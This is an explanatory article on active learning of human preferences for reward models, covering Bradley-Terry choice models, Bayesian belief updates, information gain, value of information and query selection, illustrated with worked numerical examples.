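# Active learning of human preferences: machine-made options, uncertainty about values, and human filtering

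## How a machine learns preferences from choices

In active learning of human preferences, a computer system learns what a person values by asking them to choose between options. It revises its estimate after each answer and uses the estimate to decide what to ask next. These methods exist because people can often recognise what they want without being able to write it down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is not clear how to define a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensors, but almost anybody can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In the paper's experiments, people compared video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

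Human time is the scarce resource, so it matters which comparisons a system asks people to make. Some systems choose comparisons from existing material, while others generate new options. Researchers have tested many of these methods on simulated users, which are programs that answer from a known set of preferences. The main doubt is whether the results carry over to people.

Suppose a user bakes a cake and asks an assistant how it tasted, and the assistant has some way of knowing that it was dry. The assistant could frankly say so and suggest less time in the oven, or it could reassure the user by praising the effort and the icing. It does not know how this user weighs frankness against reassurance.

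Cognitive scientists have also studied how speakers balance being informative against being kind. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, use a model in which a speaker weighs a remark's informational value, its social value, and the value of coming across as a certain kind of speaker. In the human experiment behind that model, people who wanted to be both informative and kind tended to call a one-star cake something like "not amazing". The balance that speakers projected also changed with their instructions. On a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information), it was 0.49 when they were told to be informative and 0.37 when they were told to be kind. The simplest learning methods, however, treat a user's weighting as fixed.

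An *option* is one thing that a person can judge, such as a text, a robot's path or an outcome; here it is a reply. A *query* is a question to the person, usually a choice between two or more options. The *reward function* gives each option a number for how good it is by this person's values. The assistant cannot see this function, so it learns an estimate of it, called a *reward model*.

Suppose the frank reply scores 2 for frankness and 0 for reassurance, and the reassuring reply scores 0 and 2. If a user gives frankness a weight of *w* and reassurance a weight of 1 − *w*, the frank reply has reward 2*w* and the reassuring reply has reward 2(1 − *w*). A user with *w* = 0.75 values them at 1.5 and 0.5. For a user with *w* = 0.25, the values are reversed. Real reward models are usually neural networks that take in the whole text and have no explicit weight for frankness, but the logic of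 learning from choices is the same.

### What one choice reveals

To learn anything from an answer, the assistant needs a *choice model*: an assumption about how likely a person is to pick each option, given its reward. Nearly everybody starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which covers two options. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards, then

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

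The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two replies' rewards. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a probability of 0.5 of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better reply a probability of 0.73, a difference of 3 gives 0.95, and a difference of 5 gives more than 0.99. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so choices can't show whether a user finds both replies very good or both very bad.

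Zermelo devised the formula for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount this history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) and collect some two dozen ways of deriving the formula. It is now the standard form of reward model for training language models on people's comparisons of responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it "a useful approximation of human preferences", which seems about right.

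For more than two options there is the Luce rule, from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's work of 1959. The probability of picking an option is its share of the total:

$$P(\text{A from the set } S) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{r(k)}}$$

Suppose the assistant adds a mixed reply that scores 1 on both counts. The user with *w* = 0.75 values it at 1, and the rule predicts that this user picks the frank reply about 51% of the time, the mixed one 31% and the reassuring one 19%. The odds of frank against reassuring are still about 2.7 to 1. The rule satisfies Luce's choice axiom, which means that adding or removing other options doesn't change the relative odds of any two. With only two options, the rule reduces to Bradley-Terry.

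The axiom fails when some options are nearly identical, which economists call the red bus–blue bus problem. If a user is evenly split between a frank and a reassuring reply, and a second reassuring reply is added that differs from the first by only a comma, the Luce rule lowers the frank reply's probability from a half to a third, although nothing of substance has changed. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that people still use the rule because the mathematics is so convenient. The problem matters here because a system that writes its own options can easily produce near-copies.

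Both formulas make assumptions about human error. They can be interpreted as adding a random amount to each option's reward at the moment of choice, with the person picking whichever option then has the higher total. (The random amounts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. A normal distribution gives a different formula, the probit model, which Hamilton and his co-authors say usually fits data about equally well.) On this interpretation, people make many mistakes between options of similar value and almost none between options far apart in value. The second prediction is doubtful, because a tired contractor can press the wrong key whatever the clips show. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, even the most lopsided comparison gets the expected answer only 95% of the time.

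Many versions also adjust the general level of error by dividing the reward difference by a *temperature*, which *RoDiF* (2026), a paper on training robots from unreliable feedback, describes as intuitively the human's rationality. A person with a temperature near zero almost always picks the better option, while one with a very high temperature chooses almost at random. An assistant that assumes too low a temperature treats every answer as stronger evidence of the person's preferences than it is.

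The model also cannot reproduce some patterns of choice at any noise setting. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but no assignment of one number per option produces this cycle. Ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own probability, while the Bradley-Terry model has only nine free numbers to fit them all. Another problem arises when reward adds up over time. *RoDiF* gives the example of a robot that earns reward only on reaching a goal. Two clips that both stop short have equal totals, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, even if the robot moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. A person watching would presumably see the difference at once. These are cases of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the system's assumptions about people and how people actually value or choose.

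### From answers to a belief

The usual way to train a reward model is to find the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. An alternative is to keep a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. This takes more computation, but it records the remaining uncertainty, which the system needs to choose its next question.

Say the assistant considers two hypotheses about the user. Under the first, *w* is 0.75; under the second it is 0.25. It has no reason to favour either, so each starts at 50%. The assistant shows the frank and the reassuring reply, and the user picks the frank one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a probability of 0.73 under the first hypothesis, where the frank reply is ahead by 1, and 0.27 under the second, where it is behind by 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the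 answer and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73$$

After one frank choice, the estimated probability that the user leans towards frankness rises from 50% to 73%. A second frank choice would raise it to 88%, while a reassuring choice instead would return it to 50%.

The calculation treats every answer as independent evidence. If the assistant repeats a question and the user repeats the earlier answer from memory, the second answer adds no information, but the belief still rises to 88%. The calculation also cannot assign probability to a value of *w* that was not among the original hypotheses.

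The idea of building an agent around such a belief goes back to *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011). Dewey was concerned with machines far more capable than people, and argued that an agent built to maximise a reward signal would often conflict with human goals. He proposed a "value learner" instead. The designer gives it "a pool of possible utility functions and a probability distribution" over them (quoted in the entry on the subject on LessWrong, a discussion forum), and the agent acts on the average across the pool. Utility functions here play the part of reward functions. In the cake example, with the belief at 73%, the frank reply has an expected reward of 0.73 × 1.5 + 0.27 × 0.5, or 1.23, against 0.77 for the reassuring one. The assistant would therefore be frank, while still allowing for a 27% chance of being wrong about the user. Dewey's scheme works only if the designer also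 specifies what counts as evidence about the utility function. In preference learning the choice model provides that account, so its faults matter a great deal.

How uncertain is a belief of 73%? The standard measure is *entropy*, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before the toss, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to find out. For a coin that lands heads with probability *p* the formula is

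$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and at *p* = 0.73 this comes to 0.84 bits. The assistant's belief about its user began like the fair coin and ended like this bent one, so the answer removed 0.16 bits of uncertainty. The opposite answer would have removed just as much. The *information gain* of a query is this fall averaged over the possible answers.

A choice between two options yields at most 1 bit of information, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*. Identifying one of a thousand equally likely reward functions therefore takes at least ten answers, even from a person who never errs. It takes more than sixty if every answer is as noisy as the one about the cake.

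Statisticians studied the same problem long before there were assistants to train. Optimal experimental design is the study of which measurements to make when each one uses resources. V. V. Fedorov wrote in 1972 that its purpose is "to achieve the desired precision with minimum cost", a line that opens the elicitation chapter of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course. According to the survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley had already proposed in 1956 that experimenters rank designs by the information they expect to gain. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes an experimenter who starts with a belief about some unknown quantity and a simulator that predicts the outcome of each possible experiment. For the assistant, the unknown quantity is the user's reward function, the experiment is a query, and the simulator is the choice model.

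### Collected options and invented ones

In *passive learning*, the system learns from whatever labelled examples it is given. In *pool-based selection*, it chooses its queries from a fixed set of existing options. In *query synthesis*, it constructs new options itself.

Even choosing from a pool can help a good deal. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a program that learned to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time if it had selected the posts it was least certain about, and 73% if the posts were random. Preferences are harder to check than this task, which has correct answers. Christiano and colleagues also selected from a pool, sending people the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and found that the selection made performance worse in some tasks.

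A pool may not contain the case that would decide between two reward functions, and no method of selecting from the pool can fix that. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) explain this with the trolley problem in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A train driver can stay on the current track or switch to another, and there may be people on either. One candidate reward function counts the people harmed, while another treats diverting the train into somebody as wrong even if it saves more lives. If in all the common situations one track is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other, the two functions recommend the same action, and labels from those situations fit both equally well. The functions differ only when the current track has more people and the other track is not empty. This situation is rare, but a system can construct it and ask about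 it.

The same applies to the cake example. Most cakes that people ask about are decent, so a truthful answer is also reassuring. If both hypotheses about the user give an answer the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged, so an assistant that starts at 50% is still at 50% after a thousand such conversations. It would learn more from one invented query about a ruined cake on the morning of a wedding.

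Query synthesis came into computer science through the theory of learning by asking. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied how a learner can identify an unknown concept using several types of question. One was the membership query, in which the learner asks whether a given item falls under the concept. The learner could make up the item, which soon caused trouble with human judges. Settles recounts a 1992 attempt by Baum and Lang to train a network on handwritten characters, in which many of the images the network generated were hybrids that resembled no character, so the people labelling them could not identify them. The same survey describes a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast. Even an odd mixture gave a clear result, because the yeast either grew or didn't, and the experiments cost a hundredth as much as random ones.

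Language models have made it more practical to generate options, because they can write ones that people can read. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys a shift from picking examples out of a fixed pool to generating new ones on demand, from a search space it describes as effectively infinite. But even when the options are readable, people may judge an imagined situation differently from a real one. For example, a user can rate a blunt remark about an imaginary cake without knowing how it would feel to hear it about a real one.

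### Where people filter what the system sees

So far the assistant has learned from every answer to every query it chose to ask. In practice, people select which data reach it, and this selection, called *human filtering*, can happen at three points.

People may decide which options a user sees. A developer has a sensible reason to remove harsh-sounding replies before users see them, but the assistant then gets no evidence about users who would have preferred those replies.

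People also decide which queries they answer. A user may compare two replies about a cake but skip a question about a failed marriage, and users who dislike being questioned may answer nothing. The usual statistical methods don't account for this. Fang and colleagues observe that analyses of comparison data often assume, without stating it, that the choice of what to compare is unrelated to how good the options are.

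People decide which answers and outputs to keep. When a contractor marked two clips as impossible to compare, Christiano and colleagues left that comparison out of their data, whereas they recorded "equally good" as an even split. The omission is reasonable because the Bradley-Terry model has no place for such an answer, but the reward model then gets no information about which clips people found impossible to compare, and it still assigns a number to each of them. People can also filter the system's own outputs. If developers retrain the assistant on the replies that users liked, those choices shape the next round of replies, from which users select again.

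## Theory: which question teaches the most

A system that keeps a belief about a user's values can calculate how much it expects to learn from each possible question before asking any. It ranks the questions by a score called the *acquisition function*. If this score is badly chosen, the system may ask questions that teach it nothing, or that teach it a lot about things that don't matter.

### Information gain

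The standard score is information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the belief. Write *w* for the user's unknown reward function, *q* for the answer, and *H*(*w* | *q*) for the average entropy that remains once the answer is in. The gain is then *H*(*w*) − *H*(*w* | *q*). Calculating it in this form is laborious, because the system has to revise its whole belief for every possible answer to every candidate query. But the joint uncertainty about the reward function and the answer is the same whichever of the two comes first:

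$$H(w) + H(q \mid w) = H(q) + H(w \mid q)$$

Moving two terms across gives

$$H(w) - H(w \mid q) = H(q) - H(q \mid w)$$

On the right-hand side, *H*(*q*) is the system's uncertainty about what the person will answer. *H*(*q* | *w*) is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the person's values exactly, so it measures how unsure the person is when answering. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a paper on robots that learn from choices, uses this form to describe a good question as one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

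The assistant in the cake example has two equally likely hypotheses about the user. For the dry cake, the reply that suits the user was better by 1. If three times as much is at stake for the ruined wedding cake, the better reply there is ahead by 3. For comparison, a third query offers two nearly identical replies, and a fourth offers a sensible reply and gibberish.

| Query | Chance of picking the first reply if the user leans to frankness | The same if the user leans to reassurance | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Person's own uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
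|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-copies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dry cake: frank or reassuring | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Ruined wedding cake: frank or reassuring | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Sensible reply or gibberish | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Neither the assistant nor the user knows which near-copy the user will pick, so the answer carries no information. The answer to the wedding cake question is just as hard for the assistant to predict, but the question is much easier for the user, and one answer to it teaches the assistant more than four answers about dry cakes. Ease alone doesn't help, though, because nearly every user rejects the gibberish, whatever they think of frankness.

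With a realistic number of hypotheses, a system samples reward functions from its belief, calculates the probability of each answer under each one, and computes both terms from those probabilities. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random queries and searched them for the one with the highest score. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) instead constructs a query by optimising the same two-term expression directly.

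### Volume removal and identical options

Before 2019, a popular score in robotics was *volume removal*, which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used to teach a simulated car how to drive. Before Bayes' rule rescales the belief after an answer, the weights of the hypotheses add up to less than one. The missing amount is the volume removed. Its expected value is

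$$1 - \sum_{q} P(q)^2$$

where *P*(*q*) is the probability of each answer on the current belief.

This would be a good score if people never made mistakes. Each answer would eliminate every reward function that predicted a different answer, so removing a lot of volume would mean ruling out a lot of reward functions. But if people can make mistakes, an answer can reduce all the weights by the same factor, which removes volume without changing the belief.

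Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query made of identical options gets the highest possible volume removal score, although no answer to it could teach the robot anything. With *K* options, the expression above cannot exceed 1 − 1/*K*, and it reaches that value when every answer is equally likely. This happens when all *K* options are identical, because the person then picks each with probability 1/*K*. In the table, the near-copies, the dry cake and the wedding cake all score 0.5, because volume removal depends only on how predictable the answer is, not on the person's own uncertainty.

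They attribute the method's success to the difficulty of finding the highest-scoring query. Search procedures tend to get stuck on queries that score better than their neighbours but not best overall, and those queries are often more informative than the highest-scoring one.

Even when the options differ, the difference may be too small for a person to notice. The same paper describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for plates on a kitchen table. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's favourite, so the robot splits the range in half and asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. A perfect judge would rule out half the range with one answer, but a person can't see the difference between the two speeds.

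Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second between the robot's speed and the user's favourite. A user whose favourite is 8 m/s then values the two options only 0.2 apart, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they will pick the one they prefer 55% of the time. The question yields about 0.007 bits of information. Asking about 2.5 against 7.5 m/s yields about 0.74 bits, roughly a hundred times as much, even though both questions split the range at the same point.

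Letting people answer "about equal" partly fixes this. Identical options then no longer get the top volume-removal score, because the person would often give that answer and the robot could predict it. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, this change improved volume removal, but the robot still learned faster with information gain. People in their user study also found the information-gain questions easier.

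### Choosing one question at a time

The best single question may not be the best first question in a series of ten. Finding the best series, where each question can depend on earlier answers, is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Most systems are therefore *greedy*. They ask the highest-scoring question, update the belief, and score all the questions again.

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues put a limit on how much this shortcut loses. If the queries come from a finite set and sampling errors are ignored, a greedy series that is ln(1/ε) times as long as the best series obtains at least a share 1 − ε of the best series' information. To be sure of 95%, the robot needs about three times as many questions. The proof relies on diminishing returns, or *submodularity*. A question adds less to a long list of questions than to a short one, because the longer list already provides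 some of the same information.

But in the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) state that information gain offers no such guarantee, because it is submodular but not *adaptive submodular*. Golovin and Krause (2010) introduced this stronger property in *Adaptive Submodularity* and proved that a greedy policy is competitive with the best adaptive policy wherever it holds. The property requires that the expected benefit of a question never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are.

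Information gain breaks this condition in the following example. A meal-planning assistant assigns equal probability to four kinds of user: a vegetarian who likes tofu, a vegetarian who dislikes it, a meat-eater who likes lamb, and a meat-eater who dislikes it. It can offer tofu stew or bread, and only the vegetarian who likes tofu picks the stew. The chance of that answer is one in four, so the question yields 0.81 bits. If the assistant first learns that the user is a vegetarian, the chance rises to one in two and the same question yields a full bit, so the earlier answer has made the question more useful. A list of questions fixed in advance gets no such benefit, because the assistant is equally likely to learn that the user is a meat-eater, in which case the tofu question yields no information.

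Greedy information gain does have a guarantee when people never err. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, explain that it then picks the same questions as a method that eliminates as much probability as possible, and that this method has the adaptive property. On average it needs at most ln(1/*p*) + 1 times as many questions as the best policy, where *p* is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For a thousand equally likely reward functions, that upper limit is about eight times as many, which is a weak guarantee for someone who hoped to answer only ten questions.

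*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy selection can still come close to the best when answers contain errors, even persistent ones that asking again does not average out. The proof assumes that the noisy answers separate the hypotheses well enough. When they separate them too weakly, the greedy policy fails on some problems to pick informative questions at all.

The order of different kinds of evidence also matters. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues argue that a robot should watch a person's demonstrations before asking questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it is given, but the robot can choose better questions by using what it has already seen.

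### When to stop asking

People have limited patience, so a system also needs to know when another question is no longer worthwhile. Bıyık and colleagues give every query a penalty, which can reflect how long it takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot subtracts this penalty from the query's information gain and asks the query with the largest difference. It stops when the difference is negative for every query.

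The proof of this rule again uses diminishing returns. Any list of further questions can yield at most the sum of what each would yield if the robot asked it now, and each of those amounts is smaller than that question's cost. The list's total cost is therefore greater than its yield.

However, the argument covers only lists of questions, not plans in which the next question depends on earlier answers. In the meal planner example, suppose that asking whether the user eats meat costs 1.05 and yields 1 bit, while the tofu and lamb questions each cost 0.9 and would yield 0.81 bits if asked now. Every question yields less than it costs, so an assistant following the rule stops. But if it asks about meat first and then picks the follow-up that suits the answer, it gains 2 bits for a total cost of 1.95. A system that follows the rule can therefore stop too early, although the margin here is small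 and the problem may seldom matter when all questions have similar costs.

A more practical difficulty is deciding how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, since the rule subtracts a cost from a number of bits. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues tuned the level of the cost on 100 simulated users. There is no obvious figure for a real user, because the value of a bit depends on what the system will do with it.

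### Value of information

Some uncertainty never affects a decision. The *value of information* of a query leaves it out, by measuring the expected improvement in the system's later choice. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, define it for a system that will recommend one option *x* to a user:

$$\text{value}(Q) = \sum_{q} P(q)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[r(x) \mid q] \;-\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[r(x)]$$

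The last term is the expected reward of the best recommendation under the current belief. The sum is the expected reward of the best recommendation once the belief is updated on the person's answer, averaged over the possible answers. If the system would recommend the same thing whatever the person said, the two are equal and the question has no value.

Ranking questions by value can reverse their ranking by information. Suppose a personal finance assistant is unsure which tone the user wants and how much risk the user can bear. It gives even odds on whether the user wants a blunt or a gentle tone, and the wrong tone reduces reward by 1 unit. It is 90% sure that the user could not bear a large loss, and a plan with the wrong level of risk reduces reward by 20 units. The user would correctly answer a question about either.

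The question about tone yields one bit of information. Without it, the assistant gets the tone wrong half the time, so asking saves 0.5 units on average. The question about risk yields only 0.47 bits, because the assistant is already fairly confident of the answer. But not asking carries a 10% chance of losing 20 units, and asking avoids that expected loss of 2 units. An assistant that maximises information would therefore ask about tone, although the answer about risk is worth four times as much to the user.

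Viappiani and Boutilier write that criteria of this kind can often produce better queries than those that aim to reduce uncertainty as such. But they can require a lot of computation. Finding the best query exactly took two weeks for one data set of 506 products.

They found a way around this by proving a link between asking and recommending. If the user never errs and a set of recommendations is as good as its best item, then the best set of, say, three products to recommend is also the best set of three to ask about. Good recommendation sets are easier to find. Their fastest method starts from any set and works out, for each item, what the best recommendation would be if the user picked that item. It replaces the item with that recommendation and repeats this until the set stops changing. On the 506 products, this took a twentieth of a second. The method can settle on a set that is not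 the best, and if the user makes Bradley-Terry errors, the proof guarantees only near-optimal queries.

Value of information has a weakness that information gain partly avoids. Suppose the finance user gives the wrong answer about risk one time in ten. If the answer is "I can bear a large loss", the assistant's belief moves from 90/10 to 50/50. This gives it no reason to change its plan, so the question has zero value, although it yields 0.21 bits of information. Two independent answers would save 1.44 units on average, because two surprising answers in a row would justify changing the plan. A system that scores one question at a time by its value never asks the first question, so it misses this gain.

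Golovin and colleagues prove that this kind of shortsightedness can be very inefficient. In some problems with *n* hypotheses, greedy value of information needs on the order of *n*/log *n* times as many questions as the best policy. The same is true of greedy information gain when the system measures only its uncertainty about the decision. This happens because questions that are useless separately can together settle the decision. Suppose a travel assistant must book a couple either one trip or two, depending on whether their tastes match, and each of them is equally likely to prefer mountains or beaches. Asking one of them leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so the question scores zero by either measure.

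Their alternative, called EC², links every two hypotheses that call for different decisions and asks the question that should break the most links. An answer breaks a link when it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. The couple have four possible combinations of tastes, and linking each combination where they agree to each where they differ gives four links. If one partner says "mountains", that rules out two combinations and breaks three of the four links, so the method counts the first question as useful. EC² does have the adaptive property, and the number of questions it asks on average stays within a factor of 2 ln(1/*p*) + 1 of the optimum, where *p* is the smallest probability in the prior.

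In simulations, Golovin and colleagues used a faster approximation of EC² to identify which of four economic theories described a simulated person's choices between lotteries. With noisy answers, greedy value of information did significantly worse than choosing questions at random. Information gain did better than random, and the approximation did better still. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did about as well as the approximation and finished marginally ahead. So maximising the score closest to the designer's goal at each step does not always give the best results.

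### Learning only what changes behaviour

The finance example had a single decision. A robot or a language model makes many decisions, often in situations its designers have not listed, so calculating the value of every answer for all of them is infeasible. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. They object that information gain treats every parameter of the reward function as equally worth knowing. Many different parameter values produce the same behaviour, and asking questions to tell them apart wastes the person's time.

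Their method begins with an *alignment metric*, *f*, which measures how similar two reward functions are in the respects that matter to the designer. The system then looks for the query

$$\arg\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w' \mid q}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]$$

The system supposes an answer *q*, updates the belief, draws two reward functions at random from it, and checks how well they agree. After a good question, the reward functions in the belief would all lead to similar behavior, even if their parameters differ. The system doesn't know the true reward function, so it treats each one in the belief as the true one in turn. This takes less computation than it seems to, because the system can draw its sample once from the current belief and reweight the pairs for each possible answer.

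For the finance assistant, let *f* be minus the loss from acting on one reward function when the other is true. Two random draws from the belief differ on tone half the time, with a loss of 1, so a reliable answer about tone improves the average agreement by 0.5. They differ on risk 18% of the time, with a loss of 20, so an answer about risk improves it by 3.6. The method therefore selects the question about risk, as value of information did.

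Ellis and colleagues try three metrics. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of queries, and the second whether they rank a set of behaviours in a similar way. The third, the existing measure EPIC, ignores changes to a reward function that can't affect the best course of action. Information gain is a special case of the same formula, with a metric that rewards certainty about the parameters themselves.

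The benefit is largest when a system learns in one setting and works in another. In one simulation, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient. All the questions were about one make of arm, and the test used a different make. In another simulation, the questions compared comments from an internet forum about pets' health, and the test was on a forum about philosophy. The new method beat information gain in both, and its largest improvement across the experiments was 85%. But in the forum task, the metric based on predicted answers did better than the ranking metric even when the researchers scored the results by ranking. They suspect the greedy shortcut caused this. All the answers came from simulated users with known reward functions, who followed the same choice model the method assumed.

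Golovin and Krause's result guarantees that greedy selection is near-optimal if the chosen metric makes the objective adaptive submodular, but common acquisition functions in this field lack this property.

Ellis and colleagues build on an earlier method by Wilde, Kulić and Smith that does not use the metric. It picks the two plausible reward functions that would do the most damage if one were mistaken for the other, and shows the person the best behaviour under each. This works better than information gain when the aim is to find the single best behaviour, but the system must be able to compute the best behaviour for any reward function.

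*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies the same idea in medicine. Clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, and the method chooses each pair for what the answer would reveal about a treatment's effect, rather than about everything the clinician values. The outcomes come from real patients, so the comparisons are realistic.

This all depends on the designer knowing where the system will be used. For example, the two reward functions for the train driver recommend different actions only in a rare situation. If the designer's list of situations leaves it out, a metric built from the list treats the two functions as the same, and the system never asks which is right. Under plain information gain, a question that distinguishes them would still have value.

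### How many answers a ranking takes

The results so far compare different ways of asking, while Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how many answers a task needs in total. They consider training reward models for language models on a fixed set of prompts with two responses each. The aim is to predict correctly, for every pair at once, which response people prefer. A list of numerical features, *z*, describes each pair, and the difference in reward between the two responses is a weighted sum of these features, *z*ᵀθ\*, with unknown weights θ\*.

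Common methods aim to make every estimate precise, but Zhao and Jun point out that precision is often unnecessary. Suppose the system estimates the difference between the two responses in one pair at 3, give or take 2, and in another pair at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is far less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so it already shows which response is better. The next question should be about the second pair, because its range includes zero.

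Their measure of a task's difficulty builds on this:

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2_{H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1}}}{|z^{\top}\theta^*|^2}$$

Here λ is the share of questions that each pair receives. The numerator is the variance of a pair's estimated difference under that allocation, and the denominator is the square of its true difference. The maximum finds the pair that is hardest to settle, and the minimum finds the allocation that makes the hardest pair as easy as possible. Halving all the true differences roughly quadruples the difficulty.

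Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, their main algorithm stops after a number of questions whose leading term is ρ\* times some logarithmic factors, and its final model ranks every pair correctly. The full count also includes questions from a warm-up phase and other overheads. They also prove a lower bound on the leading term for any method that is equally reliable on all problems of this type. The gap between the two bounds depends on the largest difference in reward. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, the leading term is at most 2.8 times the lower bound if no difference exceeds 3, and at most 19 times if none exceeds 5.

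A simpler greedy version asks about the pair whose margin of error most exceeds its estimated difference. The paper analyzes a case with *d* unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference ε and the rest have a difference of 1. A method that spreads its questions evenly needs on the order of *d*/ε² answers, because it keeps asking about the easy pairs until it has settled the hard one. The greedy version needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is the only problem for which the paper proves how many answers the greedy version needs, though it also tests both algorithms on real preference data.

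The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The reward must be an exact weighted sum of known features, no pair may be an exact tie, and the system must be given a limit in advance on how lopsided the choices can be. It must also be able to ask people about the same pair repeatedly and get an independent answer each time. The main algorithm repeats all the questions from its main rounds at the end, because its margins of error are valid only for questions it picked without using the answers.

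Zhao and Jun recommend asking about near-ties, which seems to contradict the example of the robot and the plates, since Bıyık and colleagues regard near-ties as the worst questions of all. Much of the disagreement is about the goal. Zhao and Jun require the right answer for every pair, so a system has to resolve the close ones however long it takes. When two responses differ by 0.1, people pick the better one 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,100 independent answers before the majority is right with 95% probability. By the standard of value of information, this is a great deal of work to avoid a loss of 0.1. A designer who cares about the size of mistakes would leave such pairs unsettled. Zhao and Jun leave open how the quality of a reward model affects the language model that trains on it.

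### Real people and the choice model

All of these theorems use a choice model in place of a real person. They include a term for the person's own uncertainty, which is supposed to steer the robot away from hard questions, but the robot calculates this term from the choice model instead of measuring the person's uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the model's accuracy limits their method.

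In the plates example, suppose the robot assumes a temperature fifty times too low, so that it treats a real difference of 0.2 as a difference of 10. It then expects the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s almost without error, and calculates that the question will yield almost a full bit of information. Maximizing information gain now selects the question it was meant to rule out. The robot also treats the user's near-random answer as conclusive and discards half the range of speeds. The mathematics is correct throughout, so no theorem about information gain would reveal the problem.

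Even a more careful model can describe people poorly. Bıyık and colleagues' formula with the "about equal" option, at the setting used in their simulations, implies that a person who sees two identical options calls them equal only 46% of the time. Most people would presumably do so nearly every time. The assumption that repeated answers are independent is just as doubtful, since people remember their earlier choices. Asking a thousand different people avoids this problem, but then the answers describe a population, and a 52.5% majority may mean that people disagree rather than that each of them is unsure.

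People may not even share a rule for choosing. After their simulations, Golovin and colleagues gave 11 people 30 choices each between pairs of lotteries, with real money at stake in one of the choices. Seven people behaved as if they were maximising their average winnings. Two fitted prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains, and the other two each fitted a different theory of risk. The sample is tiny, and the researchers treat the result as preliminary. The method could also only match people to the four theories the researchers supplied, so it would have misclassified anyone who followed none of them.

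## Theory: representing uncertainty about values

Information gain and value of information are both computed from a belief about the user, but most reward models store only a single best guess.

Suppose the assistant's best guess gives the frank and the reassuring reply the same reward, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 50% chance of each choice. The assistant might make this prediction because it has never asked this user anything, because it has learned from long experience that the user likes both replies equally, or because it learned from a crowd in which half the people want frankness and half want reassurance. Another question would help if the assistant has no experience, but would be wasted if the user is known to be indifferent. If the assistant learned from the crowd, it needs to find out which kind of person it is talking to.

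If a model keeps only a best guess of *w*, the information gain, *H*(*q*) − *H*(*q* | *w*), is zero for every query, because the model treats one *w* as certain and the two terms are equal. Such a model can show that an answer is hard to predict, but not whether the answer would provide any information about *w*.

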